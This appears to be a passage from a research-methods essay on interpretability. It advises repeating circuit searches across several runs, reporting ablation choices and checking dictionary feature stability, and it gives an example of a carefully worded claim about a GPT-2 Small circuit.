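A researcher who has found one circuit should run the search again before calling it the model's mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. The report should state what replaced the removed edges, and whether the test kept only the selected edges or every output of the selected components. If two circuits differ, the researcher should test each on the other's inputs. It also helps to try the same tests on a small model known to contain two mechanisms, since finding no difference means little if the tests could not have detected one.

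For a feature, the equivalent information is the dictionary's size and how often the feature reappears with other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often, and after brief training these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is enough for someone who takes the pragmatic view and only wants to predict or steer the model, but anyone who claims that the model itself uses a feature also has to show that changing the feature changes later steps as predicted.

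Researchers should claim only what the tests support. "GPT-2 Small names the recipient with these 1,158 edges" is too strong. A researcher could instead write: "With all edges except these 1,158 set to zero, the model outputs the recipient's name on every test prompt. It also does so when we keep only a second set of 1,289 edges, 96 of which are also in the first set. Removing the first set from the full model reduces its accuracy to 46%. We have not tested whether the model uses either set this way when it runs normally."
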